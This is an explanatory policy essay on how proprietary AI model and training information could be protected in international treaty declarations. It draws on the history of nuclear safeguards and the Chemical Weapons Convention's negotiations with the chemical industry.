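# Protecting proprietary model and training information in treaty declarations

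## What states would declare and why developers guard it

A treaty declaration is information that a treaty requires a state to submit about activities on its territory, including those of private firms. Arms control relies on declarations because inspectors need something to check. The *Declarations Handbook* (2022) of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) treats them as the basis of verification under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW administers.

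Several proposals would extend the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. States would declare large training runs (the computations that produce or further train a model), and an international staff, the secretariat, would compare the declarations with other evidence. Private companies do most of this training, so a state could meet its duty only by collecting information from them. Much of it would be confidential business information, meaning commercially valuable information that a firm keeps secret.

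*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's work into confirming that declared uses of large-scale compute (the computation that goes into AI, here thousands of AI chips running for several months) comply with the rules, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. Declarations matter to both tasks. They also give other states a basis for acting without proof of a forbidden training run, since a treaty can make refusal to cooperate a breach in itself.

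As of October 2026, no treaty with such duties is in force. On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders endorsed a statement asking UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The statement is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the White House accord American AI companies signed the same month is voluntary, and none of the accord's four layers of oversight involves a report to another state. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not require states to declare training runs. Between the two leading AI powers, the subject is still at the research stage. In *US-China Verification of Frontier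 AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and talks with authorities and industry. The contents of an AI declaration therefore exist only as proposals, and the working example of the route a declaration would take has to come from the chemical convention.

### The route of a declaration

Declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention begin with data that firms are legally required to provide. Every member state must designate or establish a national authority as its link with the OPCW and other members, according to the OPCW. This government body collects data from firms and passes it on. In Britain, it serves a statutory notice on the company. The notice that accompanies the guidance notes in the UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority's *annual past electronic declaration for discrete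 organic chemicals (DOC) and PSF-chemicals* (2025) requires the company to complete an electronic form fully and accurately by a set date.

Some chemical declarations cover planned activity. Under the UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025), a site must declare its plans if it expects to make more than 30 tonnes of a listed chemical in the coming year. The AI equivalent would be declaring a planned training run. Plans are usually more sensitive than records of past activity because a competitor who learns of them still has time to respond.

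Once the national authority holds the information, other parts of the same government can often obtain it. In the United States, chemical firms file with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Part 718* requires the government to give confidential business information to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if the chairman or ranking minority member asks in writing, and to other federal agencies for enforcing the chemical weapons statute "or any other law". The information is normally exempt from freedom-of-information requests, but officials can release it to the public if they decide that disclosure is in the national interest. They would then notify the firm, unless national security or law enforcement concerns prevented it.

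The treaty's secretariat would also read the declarations. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, allows the organisation to require only the minimum information it needs and lets only staff who need the information see it.

The declaration then goes to the other states parties (the states bound by the treaty). Under the annex, the secretariat routinely supplies members with each other's initial and annual declarations, so that each can satisfy itself that the rest comply. BIS describes this more narrowly, as disclosure of certain information on request. Recipients must protect the information at its assigned level of confidentiality, but they include rivals.

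The public gets the least information. The organisation may publish general information about how the convention is working, and it may release anything else with the express consent of the state concerned. The annex gives the firm that supplied the information no say in whether the state consents.

A treaty between two rival powers would make proprietary information harder to protect, because the only other state party would be the main competitor and declared information would have a shorter route to it. An article in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on security policy, examines a deliberately demanding case in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat would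 receive narrowly specified reports.

### What an AI declaration might contain

BIS grades the confidentiality of its chemical forms field by field. It presumes that no field is confidential on the form for plants that make ordinary organic chemicals. For Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that includes nerve agents, it treats every field as confidential except those on the certification page and the first form. An AI treaty would need a similar grading, and the table gives a rough one for eight items a declaration might include.

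| Item | What it is | Usually a trade secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory and location | The number and type of AI chips at each site, and where the site is | In part: large sites are visible, but exact counts and connections often are not |
| Planned compute | The number of floating-point operations (FLOP) the developer expects to spend on a run | Usually, at least before release |
| Start date and duration | When the run begins and how long it should last | Usually, until the run is over |
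| Architecture | The design of the model: its components, their size and how they connect | Usually, for closed models |
| Training data | The material the model learns from, and how the developer selects and mixes it | Usually; the selection more than the public text in it |
| Training methods | The code, algorithms and settings that turn data and compute into a model | Yes, apart from published techniques |
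| Evaluation results | Scores on tests of capability and safety | Mixed: developers publish some and withhold others |
| Weights | The numbers learned in training, which together with the code are the working model | Yes, unless the developer releases them |

The right-hand column is a judgement about common practice, and a developer's conduct can change any entry. For example, a company that publishes its model weights can no longer treat them as secret, though it may still guard its training data.

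Which rows of the table a state would have to declare depends on what the treaty limits. A treaty meant only to give warning might need just the first three. One that restricted training techniques could require all the training code and data before a run began, and copies of the model during it. Baker and colleagues name models, data and code, which are in the lower rows, as the information most in need of protection, especially against theft. The upper rows are sensitive too. War on the Rocks points out that chip inventories, connections and usage could show how quickly a state can mobilise compute and where its bottlenecks lie.

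*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, urges frontier companies to resume publishing information on compute, data and architecture. It argues that most or all of the leading companies in the United States and China probably understand the industry-level figures already, so publication would be unlikely to change the balance between them. This is plausible for the industry as a whole, but it carries less weight for a treaty declaration, which would describe a particular run at a named company, perhaps months before any product appeared.

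### What trade secret law protects

A trade secret is protected without registration. Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, sets three conditions for protection: the information is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Protection lasts as long as those conditions hold, which may be decades or a few weeks.

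Trade secret law forbids theft and breach of confidence but allows a competitor to reach the same result by its own work. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it) from the "improper means" it prohibits. The European Union's trade secrets directive of the same year also treats independent discovery as lawful.

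A patent gives an inventor an exclusive right in return for publishing the invention. The right normally lasts 20 years from filing and holds even against someone who later makes the same invention independently. Competitors can read the patent without weakening that right, whereas the holder of a trade secret loses the asset once it is no longer secret.

A secret can stay legally protected after a firm gives it to a government under a duty of confidence, but it loses that protection if it spreads further and becomes generally known. A court may then award damages against whoever leaked it, if the firm can identify that person and the court has jurisdiction, but no order can make the information secret again. An AI firm may not even be able to show that a leak took place, because frontier laboratories work on similar problems with similar tools, and a competitor that suddenly adopts the same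 training method can credibly claim to have found it independently. A training method may also be short enough to describe in a paragraph, so an official could remember it from a meeting without copying a file.

Confidential business information covers more than trade secrets. BIS's definition includes pricing, personnel and research data as well as "any plant design, process, technology or operating method". A treaty that protected only trade secrets in the strict sense would leave out material that firms have reason to withhold.

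### Four dangers

Developers who object to declarations may have quite different losses in mind, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

- **Leak to a rival firm.** A member of the secretariat might take a job with a competitor, or a national official might pass a file to a favoured company. The competitor saves the time and money it would have spent finding the answer itself.
- **Leak to a rival state.** A foreign government might obtain more than the treaty entitles it to, by espionage or through its nationals on the staff. It could use the information for military planning or give it to its own industry. Information that the treaty does entitle it to can follow the same path afterwards.
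- **Release to the public.** This can happen through a freedom-of-information request, a court case or a legislature. It gives no single competitor an advantage over the others, but it ends the legal protection for good.
- **Use by the receiving government for another purpose.** Here nothing leaks. A copyright or privacy regulator might take an interest in declared training data, for instance, and an export-control office in a chip inventory. The American rule that chemical declarations are available for enforcing any other law shows that this danger can be written into the treaty's own implementing rules.

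The OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) offers a way to compare these dangers. It grades the sensitivity of information by the damage that disclosure could do to a state, a firm or others, and by the selective advantage it could give to whoever receives it. A leak to one rival rates high on both measures. Public release can do as much damage but gives hardly any selective advantage, and use for another purpose may harm the firm without helping a competitor. Secrecy rules for the international staff mainly address the first two dangers. The other two depend largely on national law, and a developer may fear the last more from its own government than from any foreign one.

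### Assurance against exposure

The secretariat must learn enough to detect a violation, but anything it learns could leak. Negotiators of a comprehensive nuclear test ban faced a similar problem. War on the Rocks recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year, while the United States was asking for seven. Inspections were valuable because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also created opportunities for espionage. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspection. Other disagreements played a part, but no instrument could have settled the dispute over numbers, because each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government would accept.

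*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator keeps a registry of what its chips have done and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a treaty violation. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose also that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, and that the treaty requires a declaration for any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. If the operator accounts for all but 300,000 chip-hours, the unexplained hours amount to about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the threshold.

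That gap looks safe for one month, but over three months it adds up to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for a forbidden run in instalments. To close it, the operator would have to itemise the failed runs, small experiments and idle periods that make up the remainder, and those records would reveal how the laboratory works, which the developer would rather keep private. The secretariat would also want evidence that the registry is accurate. One method is to rerun part of a declared workload in a data centre that all sides trust, but this means bringing in the developer's code and data, which it would also rather not share.

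Arms control scholars use the term "collateral information" for anything an observer learns beyond the fact it was meant to check. The problem is larger where permitted and forbidden activities share a site, as they would here. A War on the Rocks article notes that one training cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. The article proposes making the evidence of compliance technically separable from everything else, but concedes that nobody yet knows whether this can work against a hostile state. Baker and colleagues also prefer declarations made through technology that preserves confidentiality, much of which engineers have yet to build or test under attack.

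A secretariat has good reason to keep old declarations, since inconsistencies may show only when it compares several years. But developers then have to consider what future systems, as well as current ones, could infer from the stored records. Many AI secrets probably lose their value quickly, though, and the architecture of a superseded model may be worth little to a competitor by the time it leaks. Weights that still run a product, or a data-selection method still in use, would keep their value longer.

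## Industrial secrets in nuclear safeguards, 1957 to 1990

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to protect industrial secrets since it was founded in 1957. It uses accounts, inspections and instruments, together called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material from civil uses to weapons. Article VII.F of its Statute forbids the Director General and staff to disclose any industrial secret or other confidential information that they learn through their official duties. This ban is subject to their responsibilities to the agency, so an inspector can still report to a superior. The article also bars staff from taking instructions from outside the agency, and every member state undertakes not to try to influence them.

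The agency inspected little at first, and the safeguards it began applying in 1961 covered only the items listed in each agreement. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, required states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, including material in plants that used their own technology. West European and Japanese firms were then building nuclear industries to compete with American ones and feared that inspectors would pass their secrets to competitors.

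The treaty placed no such duty on the nuclear-weapon states, so an American reactor builder could keep inspectors out while its West German competitor had to let them in. Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019), in *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, call safeguards by far the most difficult issue in the NPT negotiations and connect complaints about the burden with fears of losing competitive status. The United States responded by offering to open all its nuclear facilities to safeguards except those with direct national security significance, and Britain made a similar offer. Washington expected the IAEA to choose plants engaged in international competition and power reactors with advanced designs. The offer answered the complaint about unequal treatment by exposing American firms to the same risk of leaks, though it did not reduce that risk for anyone else.

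Governments also disagreed about who should inspect. The six members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, already had a common inspectorate and wanted to keep it, while the Soviet Union regarded Euratom safeguards as self-regulation. Under the compromise, states could conclude agreements with the IAEA individually or jointly, which let Euratom keep a subordinate role. A firm has reason to prefer inspectors from an institution it knows, but that familiarity makes their conclusions less convincing to an adversary.

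### The secrecy clauses of the model agreement

From April 1970 to March 1971, a committee open to every IAEA member negotiated a model safeguards agreement, which the agency's Board of Governors adopted in April 1971. Specialists usually call the corrected text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Nearly all later NPT safeguards agreements follow it closely.

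Paragraph 5 requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". It forbids the agency to pass anything it learns through the agreement to any state, organisation or person, except for specific information that the Board, or staff with safeguards duties, need to see. The Board may also publish summaries about the material under safeguards if the states directly concerned agree. Article VII.F binds individuals, but paragraph 5 binds the agency itself, so the agency cannot decide to share a firm's data for another purpose, even a worthy one. Paragraph 5 does not bind the firm's own government, which passes the data to Vienna.

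Paragraph 8 allows the agency to require only the minimum information it needs to do its work, which for a plant means what is necessary to safeguard the material there. Under paragraph 43, a state must provide design information covering the plant's purpose, capacity and location, its general layout, the flow of material through it, and the arrangements for accounting and surveillance, but not how the machines work.

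If a state considers some of this design information particularly sensitive, it can ask inspectors to examine it on the state's premises. The state does not have to send the documents to the agency as long as they remain available for another look. The documents therefore cannot leak from the agency's files, though inspectors may still remember what they read. This arrangement also slows the agency's work, because analysts in Vienna cannot compare the documents with new evidence whenever they want to.

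Paragraph 9 requires the agency to get the state's consent to each inspector. The agency must supply the person's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to reply. A state can therefore turn down a citizen of a competing country, or an engineer who might understand too much. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board. The state may also have its own representatives accompany the inspectors, provided this does not delay them.

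Paragraph 46 allows a special material balance area around a secret process step. The agency divides a plant into these areas, and the operator records what enters, leaves and is present in each. Suppose an area starts the year with 200 kg of uranium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 980 kg. The recorded balance is then 220 kg. If a physical count finds 215 kg, 5 kg is unaccounted for, and the agency has to judge whether measurement error could explain the gap. The compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart propose for data centres uses the same arithmetic to find unexplained chip-hours.

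When a state asks for a special area around a commercially sensitive step, inspectors can measure the material that crosses the area's boundary without studying the process inside. But someone still has to measure the 215 kg of uranium held in the secret equipment. The operator can empty the equipment into containers for weighing, which interrupts production, or provide an estimate, which inspectors must find a way to check.

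Other provisions restrict the inspectors' movements. Once the agency and the state agree on "strategic points", the places where measurement or surveillance is most useful, routine inspectors may visit only those points and examine the accounts. The IAEA text also caps the inspection effort. It allows one-sixth of a man-year for each reactor, or 50 days of one inspector's time. Military secrets receive still stronger protection. A state may withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as a naval reactor, and the agency learns the amount and composition of the material but nothing classified about the activity.

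### What other governments learn

Unlike the OPCW, the IAEA does not routinely give one state's declarations to the others. It reports its results and conclusions to the inspected state. Other governments learn the results mainly when the agency takes a problem to its Board or publishes a general conclusion that it has found none.

Even giving information to the Board carries some commercial risk, because its members are national governments and the rules for choosing them favour the states most advanced in nuclear technology, which are also the most able to exploit a leaked process. Paragraph 5 limits this risk by allowing the Board to see specific information only to the extent necessary. How much is necessary depends on the case, and a state under suspicion can expect the Board to see more than usual.

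Firms benefit from this arrangement, but their governments lose some assurance about one another. A government that doubts the inspectors' count in a neighbouring country cannot check the figures itself. It must trust the agency or rely on its own intelligence services, which may be limited in a small state.

Argentina and Brazil, which had both been suspected of seeking nuclear weapons, recovered part of that assurance by inspecting each other's nuclear activities. As Rosenthal and colleagues recount, they created a joint agency for this in 1991, and then concluded an agreement under which the IAEA also inspected both countries. Each could see the other's industry directly without opening its own to every member of the IAEA. If the two leading AI powers did the same, they would expose to each other the information that an intermediary is supposed to protect.

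### The bargain over gas centrifuges

Uranium enrichment plants were the hardest test of the model agreement. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed to separate the lighter isotope, uranium-235, which sustains the chain reaction in reactors and bombs. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect many of them in cascades. A plant built to make low-enriched fuel for power stations can produce highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) if its operator changes the connections or passes the gas through repeatedly.

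The owners of centrifuge technology kept its design secret for both commercial and security reasons. An inspector who learned how to build a good rotor could help a competing firm or a government seeking a bomb. But inspectors who stayed outside the cascade hall could miss serious misuse. If an operator fed undeclared uranium through the centrifuges and secretly removed the product, the accounts for the declared uranium could still balance.

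For more than a decade, disagreement over access to sensitive areas delayed a common approach to safeguards at gas centrifuge enrichment plants, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), which draws on released American, British and German government papers. In November 1980, the six states that held centrifuge technology (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany) began a joint project with the IAEA and Euratom inspectorates. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) describes the task as finding effective and credible safeguards that would protect sensitive information and keep the burden on operators low. An American contribution set out strategies that gave inspectors different degrees of access to the cascades.

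Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were partners in enrichment under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, but struggled to agree on a common position on safeguards. Walker shows that by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared the Dutch would conclude their own site-specific agreement with the IAEA for the plant at Almelo. Inspectors there could presumably have learned British and West German secrets too. Walker accepts that the partnership can be blamed for slowing the work, but finds a stronger case that the partnership and the limited access for inspectors it helped to produce were worth more than a separate Dutch deal.

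The project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access on 4 February 1983, according to the conference paper *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards at centrifuge enrichment*. Under this approach, inspectors may enter the cascade hall a few times a year, at times the operator cannot predict, and do the rest of their work outside it. The approach was to apply equally to all holders of the technology, so that none would gain by admitting inspectors on easier terms than its competitors. Bargaining continued after 1983. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview from a training series by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, a member of a negotiating team recalls still working on the project with the British, Dutch and Americans in 1985.

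*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes how the approach later worked in practice. It puts the number of such visits at four to 14 a year and says that the IAEA typically asks to enter within two hours of notifying the national authorities. Two hours is long enough to cover a sensitive machine, but probably too short to dismantle an illicit arrangement of pipes. The table shows what the access covers.

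| Part of the plant | What inspectors can do |
|---|---|
| Cylinders of uranium feed, product and waste | Weigh them and measure their enrichment, mostly in the storage area |
| Pipes carrying gas to and from the cascades | Trace their routes and measure the enrichment of the gas inside |
| Layout of the cascade hall | Compare it with reference photographs kept at the plant |
| Surfaces in the hall | Wipe them for traces of highly enriched uranium, a method the IAEA adopted in the 1990s |
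| Inside of the centrifuges | Nothing: rotors, bearings, scoops and housings stay hidden |

The photographs are themselves sensitive, so they normally stay in a secure enclosure that the state and the IAEA seal jointly. This applies the principle of paragraph 8 to photographs. Designers can help by running the pipes in clear view and labelling them, so an inspector can follow them without studying the machines. Some monitoring instruments limit disclosure further by indicating only whether highly enriched uranium is present.

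The bargain was possible because the signs of misuse are mostly in the piping and the gas, while the commercial value is mostly in the machines. The two may be harder to separate in an AI training run, because the code that would show whether a developer followed the rules can also be the trade secret.

A cheat might exploit weaknesses in this approach. Four visits a year leave an average of 91 days between visits and 14 leave 26, whereas the IAEA aims to detect the production and diversion of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium within a month. A small plant would take longer to produce that much, but with only four visits a year the agency must depend heavily on evidence from outside the cascade hall. Durst and colleagues add that some countries do not permit these visits at night, at weekends or on holidays, and that operators seldom let inspectors take gas samples in the hall,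 although the agency's criteria provide for it. Better instruments also create secrecy problems. A laser scanner that the IAEA uses to check a plant's layout records intricate design details, so the agency and the state must control its images closely.

### The theft of centrifuge designs

The most damaging loss of centrifuge secrets happened before the Hexapartite project began and did not involve an inspector. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO in 1972, an Amsterdam engineering firm under contract to the Dutch partner in the enrichment venture. He spent about two weeks at Almelo in 1974, helping to translate German centrifuge documents. At the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan with designs and knowledge of the firms that supplied the parts. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempting to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict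 because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

Pakistan used the stolen designs in its own enrichment programme. Its P-1 centrifuge became the basis of Iran's IR-1, and Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* estimates that Iran was operating about 6,000 of these machines in August 2021. The secret was still useful more than 45 years after the theft, long after better machines had overtaken the design in commercial use. Firms tend to judge how long a secret lasts by how long it keeps them ahead of competitors, but an old design may be enough for a state starting an enrichment programme from nothing.

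Tighter safeguards would not have stopped Khan, because the security rules that failed were those of his employer and the Dutch authorities. He had days with the documents, whereas an inspector on an unannounced visit gets a short, escorted look at the outside of the machines. One theft is not enough to establish how often inspectors leak, and thefts of IAEA documents followed in later decades. But the case suggests that a firm should compare the added risk from inspectors with the risk it already runs with employees and contractors, who usually see far more.

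### Iraq and the price of narrow access

Inspectors discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq was a party to the NPT and had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Part of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad where inspectors regularly checked declared nuclear material. Routine access was limited to the accounts and the agreed strategic points, so inspectors could check the declared material without entering the buildings nearby.

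Under paragraphs 73 and 77 of the model agreement, the agency could propose a special inspection if it considered its information inadequate, and could gain access to more places if the state agreed. If the state refused, the dispute could go to arbitration, or the Board could demand urgent action. But the agency first needed grounds for suspicion, and the limits on what it could see and collect made those grounds harder to find.

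Governments had argued since the early 1970s about whether inspectors should look for undeclared material. Rosenthal and colleagues report that West Germany and Japan favoured confining safeguards to what states had declared, while the United States argued that the IAEA could not fulfil its duty to cover "all" nuclear material unless it assumed that secret activities might exist. The two sides gradually agreed that inspectors should look for undeclared activities at declared plants, such as producing highly enriched uranium in an enrichment plant. The argument over undeclared sites continued until the discovery in Iraq settled it.

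Commercial secrecy was only part of the reason for the narrow system. Its supporters also argued that a wider search would cast doubt on whether states without nuclear weapons could be trusted, and would widen the inequality between them and the nuclear powers. A narrower system also needed fewer inspectors. The clauses that let states hide a process step or keep a drawing at the plant probably contributed little to the failure in Iraq, because the secret work was outside the declared system. Restricting inspections to agreed points and declared material did far more harm, although industry had reasons to welcome that restriction too.

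Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that safeguards designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The weapons programmes that the IAEA missed all came to light or ended before they produced a bomb, but Iraq came close. Baker argues that the shock of Iraq's programme persuaded governments to strengthen the system greatly. The resulting 1997 Additional Protocol gave inspectors wider access and kept the agency's duty to protect industrial secrets.

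## The chemical industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1978 to 1997

Nuclear safeguards covered a fairly small number of specialised plants. A ban on chemical weapons would reach much further into private industry, because many ingredients of poison gas also go into ordinary products. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, turns into mustard agent in a single reaction. The United States alone had roughly 20,000 chemical plants, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Diplomats in Geneva had been working on a treaty since the early 1970s, and they needed advice from people who ran such plants.

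### Why the manufacturers backed a ban

American chemical companies had not always favoured arms control. Some had made poison gas in the First World War, and they lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. The United States did not ratify it until 1975. By then, public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam had convinced manufacturers that military work could damage their reputation.

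The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of the country's chemical production capacity, began supporting negotiations on a global ban in 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons. The industry no longer made chemical weapons, so it had no sales to lose. Supporting a ban would improve its public image, and opposing one would do serious harm. The association also expected to do better by helping to shape the treaty than by waiting for a finished text it might dislike.

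The last of these reasons was probably the most important for protecting trade secrets. Governments wanted a ban for military and humanitarian reasons, so they might well have concluded one over the industry's objections. An association that had opposed the treaty outright would have had little say in how inspectors behaved inside its members' plants. Accepting the treaty's aim let an association argue about the details without appearing to defend poison gas.

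In October 1987 the association's board adopted a formal policy of working for the treaty. The association also set up a working group of senior executives from 10 large chemical companies, who met US officials regularly to discuss unresolved issues in the negotiations.

Another advantage of the planned treaty for American firms was that, unlike the NPT, it would place the same duties on every member. Even so, the Office of Technology Assessment judged that American companies had the most to lose from espionage, because they led the world in many new processes, while manufacturers in many other countries used older ones that were already widely known.

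### Canberra and the industry forum

In September 1989 Australia hosted a conference in Canberra that brought the Geneva negotiators together with representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. Manufacturers had previously disagreed about the proposed inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, and the secrecy of industrial data was a key issue in Geneva. After months of private talks among American, European, Japanese and Australian industries, the companies issued a joint statement expressing "unequivocal abhorrence of chemical warfare" and promising to help governments achieve a ban. The last obstacle was developing countries' fear that a ban would hold back their economies.

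Iran and Iraq, both accused of using chemical weapons in their recent war, were among the parties to the agreement. Libya and Syria boycotted the conference. The companies were therefore endorsing a treaty whose members might include governments they had good reason to distrust, and whose inspectors might come from those countries.

The conference also led to an industry forum that met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators. It included associations from the United States, Western Europe, Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia. Will Carpenter, who chaired the American association's working group, said the industry had been able to "bring the diplomats to reality" about what a technically sound treaty required. Carpenter had an interest in crediting the industry, but the Office of Technology Assessment also credits the forum with several provisions that limit how intrusive inspections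 can be and protect proprietary information.

Trade associations also supplied governments with data. The French chemical association surveyed its members, about 1,200 companies, on their production and use of the chemicals listed in the draft treaty. France passed the results, which describe the industry in mid-1991, to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva. Companies answered voluntarily, so the survey could not replace a legal duty to declare. But it gave negotiators some idea of what they were about to regulate, and firms gave the information to their own association instead of a government inspector.

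### The offer of wider inspections

The negotiators had planned to inspect plants that made listed dual-use chemicals, and most of these plants were in Western countries. In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts proposed a much wider system that would cover every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their precursors (the chemicals used to make them). Inspectors would choose among these plants at random.

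Companies that feared for their secrets had a good reason to ask for more plants to be open to inspection. Each plant would then be less likely to receive a visit, and foreign competitors would carry more of the burden. A government would also find it harder to hide weapons production in an ordinary factory. The industry's condition was that the inspection procedures had to let companies protect their legitimate business interests.

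Negotiators widened the system considerably, but by less than the industry had proposed. The US government initially favoured the industry's proposal, then became concerned about highly sensitive military facilities that made or stored the relevant chemicals. American negotiators narrowed the definition of the plants covered to keep routine inspectors out of these facilities. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower definition, to protect their young chemical industries.

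The final treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers weapons agents and close precursors with little or no commercial use. Schedule 2 chemicals have low to moderate commercial use, and Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, have large commercial markets. The treaty also covers plants that make other organic chemicals in large quantities. The Office of Technology Assessment reports early estimates that 200 to 300 American plants would exceed the Schedule 2 thresholds, about 1,000 would exceed the Schedule 3 threshold, and at least 10,000 would exceed the threshold for other organic chemicals.

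A site that makes Schedule 3 or other organic chemicals can receive at most two routine inspections a year. The total for all such sites in a country is limited to 20 a year, or to three plus 5% of the number of sites declared, whichever is less. If the United States declared 11,000 sites, the formula would allow 553 inspections, so the limit of 20 would apply and a site's chance of a visit would be about one in 550 each year.

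A country with 40 sites could receive five inspections, or one for every eight sites. If the secretariat used its full allowance, a plant in a small country would be much more likely to be inspected than one in a large country. The limit protects firms in a large chemical economy very well, and it protects a cheat there equally well.

### What the industry obtained

The negotiators finished the convention's text on 3 September 1992, and the United States and 129 other countries signed it in January 1993, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994). The table compares the industry's main aims with the result.

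| What the industry wanted | What the treaty provides | Limits of the protection |
|---|---|---|
| As little reporting as possible | The secretariat may demand only the minimum it needs | Governments still had to negotiate the forms after signature |
| Production figures in broad ranges | Ranges for Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals | Firms must declare quantities for Schedule 2 chemicals |
| Analysis of samples at the plant | The plant can ask for on-site tests that show only whether treaty chemicals are present | Inspectors may send a sample to an outside laboratory if on-site tests are inconclusive |
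| Agreement in advance on what inspectors may see | A facility agreement for each Schedule 2 plant, unless both sides waive it | Optional for Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals |
| Notice of a routine visit | 48 hours for Schedule 2, and 120 hours for Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals | The same notice helps a cheat to prepare |
| A way to exclude untrustworthy inspectors | A state may reject anyone on the list of inspectors | The firm has to persuade its government, and a rejection takes effect only after 30 days |
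| Secrecy within the new organisation | A separate annex on confidential information | Punishing an inspector depends on a government willing and able to prosecute |

A facility agreement sets out what inspectors may see, sample, record and take away at a particular site. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of a plant that uses a secret catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction. Its managers could let inspectors sample the raw material and the finished product, but not the mixture in between that contains the catalyst. This arrangement resembles the special material balance areas in nuclear safeguards. To make cheating harder, the agreement could also let inspectors take random samples from undeclared vessels connected to the declared reactors.

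On-site analysis has a similar weakness. The equipment that makes the nerve agent sarin can also make methyl parathion, a closely related pesticide. A cheat could switch to the pesticide before an inspection and leave chemical traces that inspectors could not interpret with confidence using portable instruments. An outside laboratory might be able to interpret them, but its more powerful instruments could also reveal more about the plant's legitimate products. Residue from a valve, for instance, may contain traces of everything the firm has made on that production line.

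These notice periods are long compared with the roughly two hours that operators of centrifuge plants receive. In two days a company can cover control panels, put away documents and brief its staff. It could also decontaminate a production line, although sensitive instruments can sometimes still find traces of a weapons agent in waste or on the walls and floor. Notice therefore weakens chemical verification less than it would if the evidence could be removed completely, as might be the case if an AI developer could delete its records of a training run.

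### Declared ranges and harmless data

Companies also worried about figures that appeared harmless on their own. In July 1992 the research firm SRI International finished a study, commissioned by the Chemical Manufacturers Association, of the reports that American firms already had to file with federal and state agencies. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, SRI found that a trained engineer could work out a company's technological secrets by combining data that did not individually deserve trade-secret protection with other available information. SRI also found that many chemical companies obtained their competitors' reports under false pretences, by hiring consultants or law firms to conceal who was asking.

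The study's sponsor had an interest in fewer reporting duties, and the evidence came from domestic regulation, but the same method could work with treaty data. If a declaration showed that a plant made 900 tonnes of product from 1,000 tonnes of a raw material, a competitor that gets only 800 tonnes from the same amount would learn that a better process exists and how much raw material it would save. Information about the plant's solvents or temperatures from another report could narrow the search for that process.

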